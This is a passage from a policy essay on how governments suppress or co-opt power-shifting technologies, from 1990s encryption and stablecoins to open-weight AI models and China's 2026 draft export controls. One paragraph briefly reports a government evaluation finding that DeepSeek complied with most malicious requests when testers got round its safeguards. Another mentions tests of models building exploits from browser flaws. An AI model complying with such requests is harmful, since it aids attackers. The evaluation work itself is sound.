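The European Union also licenses stablecoins, under rules that grew out of the alarm over Libra. The European Commission proposed the Markets in Crypto-Assets regulation (MiCA) in September 2020, and its stablecoin rules took effect in June 2024. MiCA requires full reserves and forbids interest, as the GENIUS Act does, but it also limits how widely foreign-currency tokens can be used. An issuer must stop creating new dollar tokens if people in the euro area use them for more than a million purchases a day, worth more than €200 million in total. Issuers must also keep at least 30 percent of a token's reserves in banks, or 60 percent for a large token, which leaves less to lend to governments. Tether did not apply for a licence, and the main exchanges had removed its dollar token for European customers by March 2025.

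The Union is also stricter about anonymity. From 10 July 2027, a separate anti-money-laundering regulation will ban banks and cryptocurrency firms from keeping anonymous accounts or handling privacy coins such as Monero, which hide the sender, recipient and amount of each payment. Europeans may still hold these coins in their own wallets and pay each other directly, but exchanging them for euros will be much harder because the ban covers the firms that would normally do it.

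Countries with weaker currencies have more to lose from dollar tokens. When a Brazilian swaps reais for a dollar stablecoin, demand for Brazilian money falls and demand for American debt rises. Brazil's central bank decided in November 2025 to treat stablecoin purchases as foreign-exchange transactions, which brings them under the same reporting rules as buying dollars. The European Central Bank is preparing a digital euro for 2029, partly so that Europeans don't come to depend on American tokens and card companies. France and Germany's objection to Libra therefore still applies in much of the world, although Washington dropped it once the tokens were backed by dollars and their issuers complied with American orders.

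### Who co-opted whom

On one reading, the American government brought the technology under its control. Private companies now sell dollars to foreigners, buy American government debt, record their customers' names and freeze money at the government's request. A government agency probably could not have done this as well, because foreigners who distrust Washington might have refused a digital dollar from the Federal Reserve.

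The other reading is that the industry bought the government's support. The SEC dropped its lawsuit against Coinbase a month after Trump took office, and Trump later pardoned the founder of Binance. The Trump family's company, World Liberty Financial, issues a stablecoin, which an Abu Dhabi investment firm used to invest $2 billion in Binance in 2025. Stablecoin issuers keep the interest on their reserves. The Treasury gave up its planned rules on mixers and private wallets and got nothing obvious in return.

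The votes in Congress help separate the two. The GENIUS Act gave the state something it wanted and passed with the support of 18 Democratic senators and 102 House Democrats. The CLARITY Act offered the state much less and failed despite record spending. Fear of that spending may have won some of the votes for GENIUS too, but money alone has not been enough. Stablecoins are therefore a case of co-option by the state, even though it rewarded the issuers well for cooperating.

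The government's gains are also more secure than the industry's. An act of Congress requires issuers to be able to freeze tokens, and the next president will inherit that power. Much of what the industry gained came from executive orders, abandoned rules and dropped lawsuits, and a new administration could reverse most of those policies without Congress.

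## What decided the outcomes: the cases compared

The American government stopped Facebook's currency, Libra, within three years, but it has never made Facebook's WhatsApp give up end-to-end encryption. It could put pressure on the company just as easily in both cases, so that alone can't explain the different outcomes.

### Thirteen cases side by side

The table lists thirteen cases by the year a government acted or first complained. An operator is someone who could change the technology or switch it off. The last column shows where each case stood about five years later, or in December 2026 for recent cases.

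| Case | Power at stake | Freely copied? | Operator? | Who gained at home | Other states | Response | Five years on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial encryption, US, 1992 | Surveillance | Yes | Software and telephone companies | Software companies, online shops | Firms in 35 countries sold rival products by 1999 | Suppress exports, co-opt with Clipper | Export limits held until 2000; Clipper failed |
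| Digital telephone networks, US, 1994 | Surveillance | No | Yes | Telephone companies | Little role | Co-opt | Companies late, but later complied |
| Encryption, France, 1996 | Surveillance | Yes | None for downloads | Businesses | Foreign programs easy to download | Co-opt | Abandoned in 1999 |
| e-gold, US, 2007 | Monetary | No | Yes | Its owners | Little role | Offer to co-opt, then suppress | Closed |
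| Bitcoin, US, 2013 | Monetary | Yes | Only at exchanges | Exchanges, investors | Policies varied | Co-opt | Exchanges register and report |
| Encryption by default, US, 2014 | Surveillance | Yes | Apple, Facebook | Apple, Facebook | Britain and Australia passed access laws | One court order, then mostly accommodate | No access law |
| Telegram, Russia, 2018 | Surveillance | No | Yes, abroad | Media, officials who used it | Foreign cloud firms carried it | Suppress | Ban lifted in 2020 |
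| Libra, US, 2019 | Monetary | No | Yes | Facebook and partners | France and Germany also objected | Suppress | Sold off in 2022 |
| Bitcoin, China, 2021 | Monetary | Yes | Exchanges, mines | Miners, traders | US and Kazakhstan took in miners | Suppress | 12% of world mining remains |
| Cryptocurrency, Nigeria, 2021 | Monetary | Yes | Exchanges | Traders, savers | Foreign platforms served Nigerians | Suppress | Licensed instead |
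| Tornado Cash, US, 2022 | Monetary | Yes | None for the contracts | Few | Dutch courts convicted a developer | Suppress | Still running; sanctions lifted |
| Dollar stablecoins, US, 2025 | Monetary | No | Yes | Issuers, the Treasury | EU limits their use | Co-opt | Too early |
| Foreign messengers, Russia, 2025 | Surveillance | No | Yes, abroad | VK, owner of Max | China had blocked WhatsApp | Suppress | Use down, but still large |

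### Control points

Whether a measure worked depended mostly on whether the government could enforce it through people or companies within its reach. Governments could prosecute e-gold's owners, frighten Libra's partners and fine telephone companies, and in each case they got most of what they wanted. But France could not find the people who downloaded foreign encryption programs, and Tornado Cash's contracts kept running after the US Treasury sanctioned them.

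Control points also help explain why governments have had more success controlling cryptocurrency than encrypted messaging. People who hold bitcoins or dollar tokens usually want to swap them for ordinary money eventually, a step that has no equivalent in encrypted messaging. The businesses that make these swaps need bank accounts and licences.

A state can gain or lose control points. Russia failed to block Telegram in 2018, then made internet providers install state-controlled filters and blocked it much more effectively in 2026. Nigeria cut exchanges off from the banks and could then no longer track the trade. The National Security Agency (NSA) argued internally about timing in 1978, when it reviewed the voice scrambler that engineers in Seattle wanted to patent. One senior official said that so many similar systems were already public that it was "too late to try to close the door", according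 to a declassified history quoted in Schneier on Security's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021). The inventors still received a secrecy order.

A government may have a control point and not use it. In 1982, as Wallerstein notes, American cryptography consisted of a few dozen researchers who published fewer than 100 papers a year, and the NSA could easily have kept track of them all. In 1980 the NSA had warned the National Science Foundation that publishing the results of projects by Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of RSA's inventors, would seriously harm national security. The foundation funded both projects, and the NSA settled for voluntary review.

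Encryption by default is a more serious exception. The FBI's director complained publicly about it in 2014, and Apple and Facebook were both headquartered in California, within reach of US law. Twelve years later, Congress has still not required either company to provide access to encrypted data. A rule that states suppress or co-opt a threat within five years of recognising it, whenever it is within their reach, would have failed here.

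A control point is also easy to find in hindsight. If Russia's 2018 ban had worked, internet providers would have looked like the obvious one. A fair test requires identifying the control point before the government acts.

### Industries that gain

American software companies helped end the export controls, and cryptocurrency companies helped win the stablecoin law. Apple and Facebook had the money and the commercial reasons to defend encryption. Britain, which is home to neither company, ordered Apple to maintain access to customers' data. That comparison supports the idea that governments protect their own industries. But Britain also had a law suited to such an order, which the United States lacked, so we can't tell from these cases which difference mattered more.

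China is the clearest case against this explanation. It had the world's largest Bitcoin mining industry, and the government drove most of it out in 2021. In the United States, Libra failed even though Facebook, Visa and Mastercard had backed it.

Companies did better when they could also offer the state something. Encryption protected the online trade that the Clinton administration wanted American firms to lead, and stablecoin issuers buy government debt and freeze tokens when authorities ask. Other companies benefit from suppression, as VK did when its messaging app Max gained tens of millions of users while Russia restricted the app's foreign rivals.

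### Competition from other states

A government may hold back from restricting a technology because it expects a rival to benefit. American software companies made this argument against encryption export controls in the 1990s, but foreign encryption products had existed for years before the US government relaxed those controls. China kept its ban on cryptocurrency mining even after many of its miners had moved to the United States and Kazakhstan. Governments also copied one another's rules, such as the requirement that cryptocurrency exchanges pass on customers' names.

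Competition has had a clearer effect on countries that feared losing access to a technology. Woodward and Rogoyski give the example of GPS, the American satellite navigation system. The United States deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate until 2000, and could still deny the service in a crisis after that. To avoid depending on it, China, Russia and Europe together spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems, called BeiDou, GLONASS and Galileo. A control point may therefore lose its value if a state's use of it, or even its ability to use it, leads others to build an alternative.

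### Courts and legislatures

Courts usually changed how a government exercised control without making it give up control. India's Supreme Court struck down the central bank's order against cryptocurrency traders, and the government taxed and registered the trade instead. An American appeals court ruled against the sanctions on Tornado Cash's contracts, but a jury still convicted one of the developers. Fear of losing in court probably helped persuade the American government to relax its restrictions on published encryption code in 2000, though France lifted its own restrictions without facing a similar legal threat.

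Judges can rule only if somebody sues. The US Patent Office can order private inventors to keep their work secret, which looks like a restraint on speech before publication. The Federation of American Scientists (2013), which campaigns against excessive secrecy, found no sign that anyone had challenged these orders in court as a restraint of that kind.

Legislatures mattered more because they could create control points as well as remove them. Congress required telephone companies to support wiretaps and stablecoin issuers to be able to freeze tokens. It also helped encryption a great deal by not passing a law, since disagreement among its members was enough to block one.

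### How much power was at stake

Libra, which every Facebook user might have adopted, worried governments far more than Bitcoin did in 2013, as we would expect if they responded in proportion to what they stood to lose. But prosecutors also pursued the Liberty Dollar, which was tiny compared with the official currency.

Encryption fits even less well. The US government promoted the Clipper chip in 1993, when encryption was hardly interfering with wiretaps, and still had no access law in 2025, when encryption was defeating hundreds of them a year. But by then police had many other sources of evidence. So a state's overall loss of power probably matters more than its loss from one source, although nobody has measured the overall loss.

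### When rulers block a technology

A ruler may care more about staying in office than about guarding the state's powers. In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2006), Acemoglu and Robinson asked why some nineteenth-century rulers kept out factories and railways, which would have given them more to tax, while others allowed them. They reasoned that new technology makes a country richer but also unsettles its politics, sometimes by enriching the ruler's opponents.

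In their model, a ruler taxes what the country produces and gets nothing once the citizens replace him. A new technology multiplies output, and therefore the value of his office, by *α*. He permits it if

*α* × (chance of staying if he permits it) ≥ (chance of staying if he blocks it)

The two chances, which must lie between 0 and 1, are:

- **If he permits it:** ½ + *μ*
- **If he blocks it:** ½ + *γμ* − (*α* − 1)

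Here *μ* is the cost of removing the ruler once the technology has arrived. If he blocks the technology, removing him costs *γ* times as much, because nothing has disturbed his hold on power. The last term counts against blocking, because the citizens know that a new ruler would introduce the technology.

As an invented example, suppose that the technology raises output by 20 percent, so *α* is 1.2, and that *γ* is 3. The values below are relative to holding office with certainty but without the technology.

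| Ruler's position | *μ* | Chance of staying if he permits | Value of permitting | Chance of staying, and value, if he blocks | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly contested | 0 | 50% | 0.60 | 30%, or 0.30 | Permits |
| In between | 0.3 | 80% | 0.96 | 100%, or 1.00 | Blocks |
| Entrenched | 0.5 | 100% | 1.20 | 100%, or 1.00 | Permits |

The contested ruler permits the technology because the citizens will probably remove him if he doesn't. The entrenched ruler can collect the extra revenue without risking his office. The ruler in between is safe only while nothing changes, and 20 percent more revenue does not make up for a one in five chance of losing everything.

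A foreign threat can change his mind, because a richer country is harder to invade. Suppose his country has a 50 percent chance of escaping invasion without the technology and a 60 percent chance with it. Permitting the technology is then worth 0.96 × 0.6, or 0.576, and blocking it is worth 0.5, so he permits it.

Acemoglu and Robinson place Britain and, later, Germany among the entrenched cases, the nineteenth-century United States among the contested ones, and Russia and Austria-Hungary in between. Russia's rulers resisted railways until they lost the Crimean War. Rulers are more likely to block a technology when their office brings them income that doesn't depend on it, such as rents from land worked by serfs, because they have more to lose. Acemoglu and Robinson call their reading of these histories "necessarily speculative".

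The model fits parts of the later record. American politicians in 1999 faced contested elections and could win support by loosening controls on encryption. In 2024, after Chinese hackers had broken into American telephone companies, officials who had long resisted end-to-end encryption advised people to use it. But Russia blocked Telegram during a war in which its front-line troops relied on the app. China's leaders look entrenched, yet they banned Bitcoin. They may feel less secure than they appear, or may have seen little to gain from Bitcoin.

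The model also leaves out co-option. A ruler who can license a technology or build his own version may get much of the gain with less of the risk. If co-option raised the middle ruler's chance of staying in power from 80 to 90 percent, permitting the technology would be worth 1.08, and he would no longer block it. China did something similar by promoting WeChat and the digital yuan, and the United States did so by licensing dollar tokens it can freeze.

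More fundamentally, no American president was likely to lose office because the FBI could not read a message. The model therefore fits governments that fear organised opposition better than it fits a police agency that wants to keep a source of evidence.

### Nuclear materials and nuclear secrets

Nuclear technology offers an outside check on these cases, because the United States tried to control both the knowledge and the materials. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* provided for government control of the production, ownership and use of fissionable material, which can sustain a chain reaction. A 1951 amendment restated the ban on possessing or transferring this material without permission.

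The 1946 act also restricted all data on making atomic weapons. According to Physics World, the historian Alex Wellerstein notes that the wording could make such information "born secret", whoever thought of it. The Soviet Union, helped by spies, tested a bomb in 1949. In 1979 the American government went to court to stop a magazine from publishing Howard Morland's article on how a hydrogen bomb works. According to Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, Morland had no access to secret documents and had worked out the design himself. The government eventually dropped the case.

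Control of the materials lasted much longer. Less than 1 percent of natural uranium is the kind that a bomb needs, and separating it takes an industrial plant. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes how international inspectors count nuclear material and monitor it with seals and cameras. The paper argues that export controls work reasonably well on physical goods that officials can trace and less well on software that people can copy. Similarly, China's Bitcoin ban had more effect on mining, which needs machines and a great deal of electricity, than on private trading.

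Nuclear controls lasted partly because the materials were scarce. Governments also agreed that private people should not own bombs, and hardly any company wanted to sell them. The United States still benefited from the technology, since it kept the weapons for itself and, from 1954, let private companies run power reactors under licence. Few of the cases in the table combine scarce materials, weak private demand and a state that kept the benefits.

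### Missing cases and borrowed lessons

Thirteen cases are too few to separate five explanations. Even if each explanation simply applied to a case or didn't, there would be 32 possible combinations, and most would have no example. Eight of the thirteen cases are American, partly because American courts, auditors and leaks produce unusually good records.

The cases also influenced one another. Satoshi Nakamoto blamed central control for the failure of earlier digital currencies and designed Bitcoin without an operator. Alarm over Libra helped produce Europe's stablecoin rules, and the NSA's secret methods gave companies a reason to adopt encryption that also shut out the police. A government that succeeds against one technology may therefore make the next one harder to control.

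Some technologies never reached the public. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues that known examples understate how often governments hold a technology back, because people remember the dangerous technologies that spread and forget those that governments abandoned. Most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states began or considered never produced a weapon. The Soviet Union cancelled OGAS, an early plan for a national computer network.

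Patent secrecy orders give a rough idea of what might be missing. According to a US Congress report, the number in effect rose from 3,435 in mid-1951 to 6,149 at the end of 1958. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* lists 6,471 at the end of the 2024 fiscal year. Only 76 of the 674 orders issued in the previous five years applied to private inventors, so most covered work the government already had an interest in. Nobody outside the government can tell whether any of these orders stopped a product that would have mattered.

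Co-option can also stay hidden. In the early 1980s the Dutch company Philips sold the PX-1000, a pocket device that encrypted messages with DES. ScienceBlogs' *How the NSA weakened an encryption device* describes how the NSA induced Philips to replace DES with a probably much weaker cipher in a version released in 1984. Customers could not have known, and the CIA's ownership of Crypto AG stayed secret for even longer. Some governments that seem to have accepted encryption may therefore have found a way around it.

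## Open-weight models, 2019 to 2026: from deliberate tolerance to drafted controls

In February 2019 the American company OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write plausible paragraphs on almost any subject. It held back the full model's weights, fearing that people would use them to mass-produce spam and fake news, and published a much smaller version instead. Larger versions followed in May and August. That month, two recent graduates of Brown University published their own copy of the full model, built with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI released the original in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

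OpenAI made these decisions without any government trying to make them for it. The episode showed that a developer gains little by withholding weights that others can afford to reproduce. Reproducing a leading model now costs far more than two graduates could raise, so a developer's decision to publish matters more than it did in 2019.

### Washington decides to wait

American politicians took an interest in 2023. That February Meta shared the weights of a more capable model, LLaMA, with approved researchers, and someone leaked them within about a week. Two senators complained to the company, but in July it published the next version for almost anyone to use.

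In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI directing the Commerce Department to study the risks and benefits of published weights. The order also required developers to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Several laws and proposals have since used the same number.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a branch of the Commerce Department, finished the study in July 2024. It looked at marginal risk, meaning what published weights let people do that they could not already do with closed models, search engines or textbooks. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It advised the government not to restrict publication for now, but to monitor what the models could do and be ready to act.

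This was tolerance but not yet accommodation, because officials did not think they had lost any control. The advice made policy depend on how quickly open models improved.

California's legislature was less patient, and in August 2024 it passed a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophic misuse and to be able to shut their models down. Companies and researchers who published weights objected that they could not take responsibility for what others did with the copies. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

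### A licence for closed weights only

In January 2025, in its last week in office, the Biden administration issued a rule on the spread of advanced AI. The rule is best known for limiting chip exports, but it would also have required a licence to send most countries the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with at least 10²⁶ operations.

The rule exempted published weights. Officials judged that the benefits of publishing outweighed the risks for now, and a licence can't keep foreigners from getting a file they can download. The rule also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best published one, so every advance in open models would have reduced the number of closed models it controlled.

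In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. It said the rule would have burdened American companies and offended friendly countries.

### DeepSeek and the case for American open models

A week after the rule came out, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that worked through problems step by step and came close to OpenAI's best product in mathematics and programming. Its licence let anyone use, alter or sell it. On 27 January 2025 Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, lost almost $600 billion in market value. DeepSeek said the final training run for the underlying model cost about $5.6 million, excluding research, failed experiments and the price of the chips.

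Until then, Americans had mostly argued about whether their own published weights would help China. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some at army institutes, had adapted one of Meta's models for military intelligence work. After R1, one of the best open models was Chinese. An American ban on publishing weights would have removed American companies from the competition and left the Chinese models available.

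*Beyond DeepSeek*, by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, recounts how Chinese developers had turned to open weights after two shocks in late 2022. In October the United States restricted exports of the most powerful chips to China, and the next month OpenAI released ChatGPT. Publishing weights helped latecomers find users. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a congressional commission, reports that by March 2026 people had built more than 100,000 models from the Qwen family, made by the Chinese company Alibaba. Luong argues that low prices and open weights bring in users, whose work improves the models and attracts more users.

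The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, endorsed open models for much the same reason. It said they could become worldwide standards in business and research, and called for "leading open models founded on American values". It left the decision to publish to each developer and promised researchers and start-ups easier access to computing power. Two weeks later OpenAI published the weights of two language models, its first open ones since GPT-2, although it had been planning the release for months.

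With the plan, Washington moved from waiting to a form of co-option, hoping to use American open models to spread American influence. But under the same plan, the Commerce Department was to test Chinese models for censorship and propaganda. That September, the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a critical evaluation of DeepSeek. When testers used a common way around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested.

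### Europe exempts the smaller models

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets lighter duties for developers who release their model's weights under a free licence and publish information about how the model is built and used. They do not have to prepare the technical documents that closed developers owe regulators and businesses that build on their models, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. These duties began to apply in August 2025.

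The lighter treatment ends when a model poses "systemic risk", which the act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are public. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. It can also order a model off the European market.

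The European Union never treated smaller open models as a loss of power, so its tolerance of them is weak evidence of how it would respond to AI that it did see as a loss of power. Most of the duties it imposes for larger models are ordinary product safety rules. The requirement to notify officials comes closer to co-option, because it gives them early knowledge of the most powerful models.

### Kimi K3 and the shrinking lag

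Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. According to *China* (2026), a briefing by the risk consultancy AKE Group, independent evaluators ranked it third among all model families on several combined benchmarks, behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. The release reopened an argument in Washington about whether open weights should face restrictions like those on advanced chips.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how far open models trail closed ones at hacking, based on how long ago a closed model first did equally well on the same tests. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. For AI abilities in general, AISI's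 *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the lag at four to eight months, based on other organisations' data.

At that pace, if a closed model with a dangerous new skill came out in January, anyone with the hardware might be able to run an equivalent starting sometime between May and August. Governments and software companies would have until then to fix the weaknesses it could exploit.

A lag of a few months can still leave a large difference in ability when models are improving fast. The Decoder reports that AISI and CAISI tested how far Kimi K3 could get in turning each of 41 flaws in V8, a component of the Chrome browser, into a working attack. The leading American models averaged 76.2 percent. Kimi K3 did much worse and could not manage the hardest levels, though it beat GLM-5.2. The Decoder suggests that distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers, may explain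 the gap.

### Bans in government offices and talk of a wider one

American governments first acted against Chinese models by restricting their use on government computers. In early 2025 Texas, New York and Virginia banned DeepSeek from state devices, and the Commerce Department later banned it from its own. These bans mainly targeted the app, which sends what users type to servers in China. A company that runs the published weights on its own machines doesn't send any data to DeepSeek.

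Congress went further in the defence law it passed in December 2025, which required the Pentagon to remove AI developed by DeepSeek or its parent company from its systems. A bill introduced in June 2025 would bar federal agencies generally from using Chinese models. Senator Josh Hawley had introduced a broader bill that January, which would have prohibited importing AI technology from China. Critics pointed out that it could have made downloading DeepSeek a crime.

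Another possible tool was the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which Americans may not export certain goods without a licence. In January 2025 the department added Zhipu, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models. In April the *New York Times* reported that the administration was considering penalties to stop DeepSeek from buying American technology. But the list restricts exports to a company and does not forbid Americans to use what it publishes. Zhipu later released GLM-5.2, one of the two open models in AISI's comparison. The listing may have made it harder for Zhipu to get chips, but did not stop it from being a leading open developer.

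In July 2026, days after the release of Kimi K3, Axios reported that some officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open weights. Many technology companies responded with a letter supporting open models, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted it online. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model, so it gains from open weights whoever makes them.

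Some people accused Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, of wanting a ban to protect its business. Its chief executive denied this in *Our position on open-weights models* (Amodei, 2026), writing that the company had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful models than America's and use them for military superiority or repression. A ban on American companies would not prevent that, since such a government could use its models whether or not it published them.

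A ban would also force companies that use Chinese models to find replacements. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, noted that most of the capable open models were Chinese, and urged the government to make safer American ones a national priority. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warned that America's strategy of focusing on the most advanced models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposed a legal safe harbour to encourage American developers to publish their models. In November, Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, was still asking what form a ban would take and whether anyone could carry it out.

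The United States was therefore suppressing Chinese open models in parts of its government while private companies used them. Its reluctance to go further doesn't yet amount to accommodation, because officials were openly considering a ban only months ago.

### Beijing encourages openness and drafts controls

On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot released Kimi K3, President Xi Jinping opened an AI conference in Shanghai and called on countries to encourage open source. Many listeners took this as a promise that China would keep publishing its models, but Webster (2026) noted in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Xi's next point was about keeping AI secure and controllable. Chinese law on generative AI likewise requires equal emphasis on development and security. Webster concluded in August that Beijing had not decided how to balance the two.

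Four days after the speech, the *Financial Times* reported that the commerce ministry was consulting AI and chip companies about tighter export controls. Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026) lists Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu among the companies consulted. Yuyuan Tantian, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, reported in *What is China's "AI ban" about?* (2026) that work on the draft had begun in the first half of the year. Two lawyers who took part told Yuyuan Tantian that officials kept adjusting the technical limits as the industry advanced, and that the published version reflected many of the companies' concerns.

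A failed sale had given the government another reason to act. Manus, a company that had developed an AI agent in China, moved its headquarters and main staff to Singapore in 2025, and that December Meta announced it would buy the company for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. According to *Nowhere to Run* (Rong, 2026), a Chinese magazine article, Chinese agencies began investigating within two weeks and in April 2026 ordered the parties to undo the deal. Manus declared itself independent again in August. Rong sees the case as an important push towards permanent export rules.

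### The three tests in Announcement No. 48

China's commerce and science ministries published their draft, Announcement No. 48 (Ministry of Commerce, 2026), on 16 October 2026. It would add 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Twenty-three concern AI, and the rest concern medicine and solar power. Exporting a restricted technology requires a licence. In August 2020, when the American government was trying to force the sale of TikTok, China added the technology behind the app's recommendations to the same catalogue, which gave it a say in any deal.

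The annex to the announcement, as Rong describes it, restricts the core technology of a large model that meets any one of three tests:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations
- it has at least 2 trillion weights
- it ranks among the ten most capable models in the world

The first test uses the same number as Biden's executive order and the rescinded American rule. The second can catch models that the first misses, because many large models use only a small part of their weights for each token, or piece of a word. A common rule of thumb estimates the operations needed for training by multiplying the number of weights used for each token by the number of tokens in the training text, and then by six. A model that has 2 trillion weights, uses 50 billion of them for each token and learns from 30 trillion tokens would take 6 × 50 billion × 30 trillion operations to train, or 9 × 10²⁴. That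 is less than a tenth of the Chinese limit and just under the European one, but the model is large enough to meet the second test.

The ranking test keeps pace with progress because it covers only the top ten models. Fixed limits cover more models every year as computing gets cheaper. The ministry says it will remove outdated technologies from the catalogue, but officials will need to revise the fixed limits regularly if they want to control only the leading models.

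By Rong's count, three Chinese models exceed 2 trillion weights: Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0. DeepSeek V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten. The draft excludes technology that is already public, so its restrictions would not apply to the published versions of Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The exclusion does not cover ERNIE 5.0 because that model is closed.

Other controls depend on a model's training data or purpose. The draft prohibits exporting models trained on what China classes as "core data" and restricts exporting those trained on "important data", whatever their size. It restricts exporting the technology behind high-performing agents, and prohibits it if the agents are mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or sensitive government work. It also prohibits exporting AI technology for writing and mutating malicious code.

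### One foreign customer or the whole world

The draft applies when restricted technology moves from China to another country. *Commerce Ministry explains the revised export catalogue* (Xie and Huang, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, describes how a ministry spokesperson applied this rule to different ways of supplying a model.

| How foreigners get a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
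|---|---|
| Through an app, a website or another online connection | Outside the rules |
| As a light version on their own device | Outside the rules |
| By downloading weights that are already public | Outside the rules |
| From new weights that a developer wants to publish | Automatic licence or similar |
| From the Chinese company's own cloud servers abroad | Automatic licence or similar may apply |
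| As a full copy on their own computers | Export licence |

Online customers never receive the weights, so the Chinese company can still cut them off. The American order to Anthropic in June was stricter because it also covered online use.

As the last rows show, a company that wants to install an unpublished model on one foreign customer's computers needs a licence that officials may refuse, but a company that wants to give the same model to everyone gets nearly automatic approval. This makes more sense as industrial policy than as an effort only to keep dangerous abilities out of foreign hands. Publishing wins users for Chinese technology around the world, while a private sale could give one rival exclusive use of it, as Meta would have had with Manus. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, gives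 a similar explanation, quoting Chinese analysts who say that the country used to depend on imported technology and now also has its own to protect.

As part of the official case, the spokesperson also told Xinhua that technology such as the malicious-code tools could threaten national security in the hands of "non-state actors" or malicious organisations. This was a public acknowledgement that AI can shift power away from states. The draft is meant to stop the export of those tools while making it easy to publish general-purpose models, but AISI's results show that a general-purpose model can also help with hacking.

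### A register that is already in force

The export limits were only proposals, and the public had until 15 November to comment. But one part of the announcement took effect at once. From 16 October until the revised catalogue comes into force, anyone exporting a listed technology must first register with the commerce ministry, even if the export has already begun. The duty applies to:

- transfers of ownership to foreigners
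- licences that let foreigners use the technology
- changes that put its owner under foreign control
- other cases the ministry specifies

The exporter has to report who will receive the technology, in which country, for what purpose and at what price. According to CCTV News' *Commerce ministry spokesperson answers questions on the export catalogue* (2026), the ministry wants to learn about demand for these exports and guard against possible risks. These reporting requirements suit a sale better than a public release, since a developer can't name everyone who might download a file.

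Developers registered their public releases anyway. A week after the announcement, Yuyuan Tantian reported that DeepSeek and another leading Chinese developer, MiniMax, had registered, released models openly and licensed them abroad. Neither company immediately replied to Reuters' questions, according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026).

Under China's registration requirement, officials learn of a release beforehand and receive details about its purpose. This gives them more than US officials got from the notices Americans once had to send when they published encryption code. Once the catalogue takes effect, developers will also need a licence. Caixin's *China restricts or bans exports of 40 technologies* (2026) confirms that future open releases will qualify for automatic licences and that the rules will not cover earlier ones.

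This is co-option, because Chinese developers may still publish while the state gains advance notice and a licensing requirement that it could later tighten. The outright prohibitions are suppression, but they cover a much narrower set of technologies. In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke writes that Beijing is not stopping the flow of models now but is making clear that it can. The commerce ministry, with other departments, can revise the catalogue without a new law. It could use that power to delay Kimi K3's successor, but not to recall the copies of Kimi K3 that foreigners already have.

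## Where a state could control published weights

China's draft rules apply to developers before they publish a model. To control it afterwards, officials have to regulate someone else. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. The table covers a model's path from the data centre to a user's desk.

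| Stage | Whom the state could order | Main cost | What would leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Owners of large data centres | Slower research at home | Training abroad or over the internet |
| Chips | Chip makers, exporters, cloud companies | Lost sales, and rivals who build their own | Smuggled chips, rented foreign computers |
| Release | The developer | Fewer users for domestic models | Foreign releases, stolen weights |
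| Hosting | Download sites, cloud companies | Dearer AI for their customers | Foreign hosts, file-sharing networks |
| Business use | Any firm with premises and auditors | Replacing models already in products | Private servers, models of disguised origin |
| Private use | Individuals, one at a time | Searching people's computers | Almost everything |

### What fits on a laptop

The effect of each order would depend on the hardware a model needs. Users can round each weight to four bits, or half a byte, with some loss of quality. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights then take up 1,400 gigabytes (GB). A model with 27 billion weights, such as the largest of Google's Gemma 3 family, takes up 13.5 GB.

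| | Size | What it takes to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Private key to a Bitcoin wallet | 32 bytes | Any phone |
| PGP in the 1990s | Less than one floppy disk (1.44 megabytes) | Any home computer |
| Model with 27 billion weights | 13.5 GB | A good laptop with 32 GB of memory |
| Kimi K3 | 1,400 GB | At least 18 specialised processors with 80 GB each |

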